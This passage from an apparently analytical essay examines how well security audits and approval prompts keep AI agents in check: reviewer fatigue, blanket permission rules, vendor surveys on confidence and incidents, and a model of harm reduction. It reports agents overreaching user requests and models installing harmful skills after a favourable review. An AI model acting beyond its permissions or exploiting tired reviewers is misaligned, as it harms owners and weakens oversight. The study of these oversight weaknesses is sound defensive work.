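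It is also hard to know why a warning was never fixed. *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025) calls a warning "non-actionable" if developers never dealt with it, for whatever reason, and notes that some of them may not have known it existed. An old finding on an agent could likewise mean that the operator accepted the risk, didn't believe the report, or never opened it.

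Whether findings get fixed probably depends a good deal on whether fixing them is someone's job. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of the research, describes a study in which developers engaged substantially more with security warnings on projects that had a dedicated security engineer or a team member responsible for security. It also cites a Microsoft survey in which developers said they would accept missing some real faults in exchange for far fewer false alarms. The small firm with the mail assistant has no security staff, so a short report that is mostly right may lead to more repairs there than a long one that catches everything.

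### Approval prompts and tired reviewers

Some fixes for audit findings leave decisions to a person. For example, the owner can clear OpenClaw's finding about full command execution by requiring approval for commands. How much this helps depends on how people respond to the approval prompts.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The 93% mentioned earlier comes from an older Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they do push back on larger decisions.

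Anthropic also tested whether people approve permission prompts carefully or by reflex. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode, the automatic alternative to human approval, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

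The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an owner would. But the testers who had already answered 50 prompts had no less at stake than the others, so low stakes alone don't explain the decline. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its product.

People may be less careful with permission requests than they say they are. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In an experiment described in BYU Marriott's *Don't Get Hacked! Study Shows People Ignore Online Warnings*, people said they cared about web security but behaved as if they didn't, and measurements of their brain activity predicted their behaviour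 better than their own answers did.

Frequent prompts also lead users to loosen their settings. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover interpreters such as Python, so they allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. An owner who turns on prompts to pass one audit check may therefore tire of them and create a blanket approval that another check flags.

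*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved everything in advance. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, approving `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code the script contains.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that a guard can protect better by requesting approval five times than three hundred times, because the reviewer still reads the fifth request. An audit rule that rewards prompts before deletions or payments therefore makes more sense than one that rewards prompts before every action.

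### Surveys of confidence and incidents

Several surveys published in 2026 asked organisations how confident they were in their control of agents and whether anything had gone wrong. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers for the security vendor Cequence. The Cloud Security Alliance published two surveys with different sponsors, *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) and *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, commissioned its own.

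| Survey | Respondents | Confidence | Reported trouble | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA | 202, at organisations with 1,000 or more employees | 94% very or somewhat confident that their agents had no excess access | 29% measurable impact, 36% a near miss | Cequence |
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | 68% highly confident that they could see their agents | 65% had an incident in the past year | Token Security |
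| Cloud Security Alliance, late 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | 16% highly confident of detecting threats specific to agents | 47% had an incident in the past year | Zenity |
| Gravitee | 750 technology executives | 82% of executives confident in their policies | 88% "experienced or suspected" an incident | Gravitee |

The EMA survey has the clearest sign of misplaced confidence. Only 33% of its respondents said that new agents received just the access their task required, so 67% did not say so. Since 94% were confident, at least

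94% + 67% − 100% = 61%

of respondents were confident that their agents had no excess access without limiting new agents to what they needed. Some of these organisations may trim the access later. The wording also matters, because Cequence describes the 94% simply as "confident", while TechInformed gives the answer as "very or somewhat confident".

In the January survey, 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. By the same arithmetic, at least half of all respondents had made such a discovery and were still highly confident that they could see their agents. These answers can be consistent, because a firm that searches properly will find unknown agents and may have good reason to feel more confident afterwards.

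Gravitee's two figures are harder to compare. The 82% comes from SidClaw's *88% of orgs had AI agent incidents*, which describes a sample of more than 900 executives and technical staff instead of 750 executives. The 88% includes incidents that firms only suspected.

Confidence isn't high in every survey. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of more than 300 security executives, fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access, or what they were allowed to do. In another survey from the Cloud Security Alliance, nearly three quarters of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary. People may judge agents in general more harshly than their own.

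The sponsors sell products for the problems these surveys describe, and Token Security and Zenity also helped write the questionnaires. The published results don't compare incident rates between confident and unconfident organisations, or between those that had passed an audit and those that hadn't. The surveys are decent evidence that misplaced confidence exists, but not that audits cause it.

### Whether a passed audit leads people to grant more access

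No published study seems to have directly tested how clean reports affect operators' decisions. Researchers could easily test this by showing operators the same agent with a clean report, no report, or a clean report that lists what the audit didn't check, and then asking which accounts they would connect to the agent.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the closest experiment, in which 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model referred to them. A third group first set four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things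 and reading private data.

The people who had written rules approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the first group and 46.1% in the second. They felt no less in control. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with safety.

Yan cautions that the comparison can't establish this. The rule writers saw prompts only where they had chosen "ask", and the most cautious people may have avoided some prompts by choosing "never". But that can't explain the whole gap. Of all 245 overreaching actions in the rule-writing group, including those that a "never" rule blocked, 148 (60%) went ahead. The groups also differed in other ways, including when they made their decisions, so the reason for the gap remains unclear.

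People grant more permissions when they believe the environment is safe. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55.1% said the same when safeguards limited risky actions. This is reasonable if the sandbox works, but dangerous with the OpenClaw configuration that contains sandbox settings but leaves the sandbox off. An audit that catches this fault corrects the user's false belief that the sandbox is on, as well as the setting itself.

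Risk homeostasis is the broader theory that people take more risks when they feel safer, until they return to the level of risk they are comfortable with. Renaud and Warkentin (2017), in *Risk homeostasis in information security*, describe a bitter dispute over whether the effect exists. In one experiment they discuss, people who put on a seat belt after driving without one drove faster, but separate groups with and without belts showed no difference. Noticing the change may therefore matter more than the protection. An owner sees such a change when an audit report goes from eleven findings to none.

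Studies of computer users point the same way, though weakly. In a survey with 176 usable responses, Zhang, Reithel and Li (2009), in *Impact of perceived technical protection on security behaviors*, found that people who felt better protected by technology had less intention of following security policy, with other factors held fixed. Jardine (2020), in *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software*, surveyed 1,072 people and found that those with commercial antivirus software were more likely to report having had a security incident in the past year. The gap shrank by about seven percentage points with each year of use. Incidents may lead people to buy the software, and the software may make incidents more visible. Jardine adjusted for both possibilities, but a survey can't fully rule them out.

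The effect of a favourable review is much clearer for models. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) asked five models to install harmful skills in 401 cases. Without an endorsement, four of the models never did so and the fifth did in 5.5% of cases. When an earlier review had endorsed the skill, the installation rates ranged from 25% to 100%. This result matters to a firm that lets its agent read audit reports and install its own skills, but it doesn't show how the firm's staff would react.

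### How much a repaired audit report can reduce harm

Suppose that a share s of an agent's expected harm comes from faults the audit has rules for, so that repairing those faults would prevent it. The audit finds a fraction r of these faults, and the operator properly repairs a fraction f of what it finds. If r and f give more weight to faults that do more harm, then

reduction in expected harm ≤ s × r × f

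The product is an upper limit because an attacker who finds the gateway closed may try the inbox instead, and because a repaired setting can become unsafe again.

The values below are assumptions for two invented agents. The first has a control panel on the internet, and most of its expected harm comes from strangers who might reach that panel. The second has a closed gateway but can move and delete its owner's files, and most of its expected harm comes from its own mistakes.

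| | Exposed interface | Agent's own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| s, share of harm the rules cover (assumed) | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| r, fraction of those faults found (assumed) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| f, fraction of findings repaired (assumed) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Largest reduction in expected harm | 50% | 6% |

For the first agent, r and f are high because a program can easily detect an open panel and the owner can usually close it with one setting. For the second, r is lower because an audit may not flag a permissive default, and f is lower because tighter permissions can interfere with work. The second agent may be more typical, since the most common cause of real harm in the ROGUE-AI catalogue was an ordinary action on the wrong target.

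A better scanner wouldn't help the second agent much. Finding every covered fault would raise the maximum reduction in harm from 6% to 10%, and repairing them all would raise it to 20%. Addressing the other 80% would require new rules or protections that the audit doesn't check, such as tested backups.

The same numbers show how much false assurance an operator can afford. Suppose that a clean report leads the owner to give the agent more access or watch it less, which increases the remaining harm by a fraction g. Even with the full reduction, the owner comes out ahead only if

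(1 − srf)(1 + g) < 1, or g < srf / (1 − srf)

For the first agent, the limit is 0.504 / 0.496, or about 1.02, so the remaining harm could double before it cancelled the benefit. For the second, it is 0.06 / 0.94, or about 0.064, so an increase of just over 6% would leave the owner worse off than with no audit. Connecting the agent to another important account could easily do that.

If the first report is clean, the owner has no findings to fix, so the audit hasn't reduced harm. It has only given the owner some evidence that the agent is safer than a typical one. If the owner grants the agent more access because of the report, that adds risk with no repairs to offset it, although the work the agent can do may be worth the risk.

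### The case for a cheap audit

An audit can be worth running even when it reduces expected losses only slightly, because it takes little time. If the second agent's expected losses were $5,000 a year (another invented figure), a 6% reduction would save up to $300 a year. Running the command takes a minute, and even if the owner then spends an hour or two checking the findings and making repairs, the savings could exceed the value of that time. The case for auditing an agent like the first one is far stronger, because a single repair might remove half of its expected harm.

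The reply holds if the report states its scope and the owner reads it. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend that security training stress the limits of technical protection instead of exaggerating its power. Nobody seems to have tested whether a scope statement changes what operators do with an agent, and people who click through permission prompts may well skip a paragraph of caveats too.

The result itself should therefore state what the audit covered, instead of just showing a green tick or "no issues found". For the small firm's mail assistant, it could read: "We found no faults in file permissions, network access or sandbox settings. We did not test whether the assistant obeys instructions in incoming mail or deletes the wrong messages." This is short enough to read, and it gives the owner two reasons to hesitate before connecting the payroll system.
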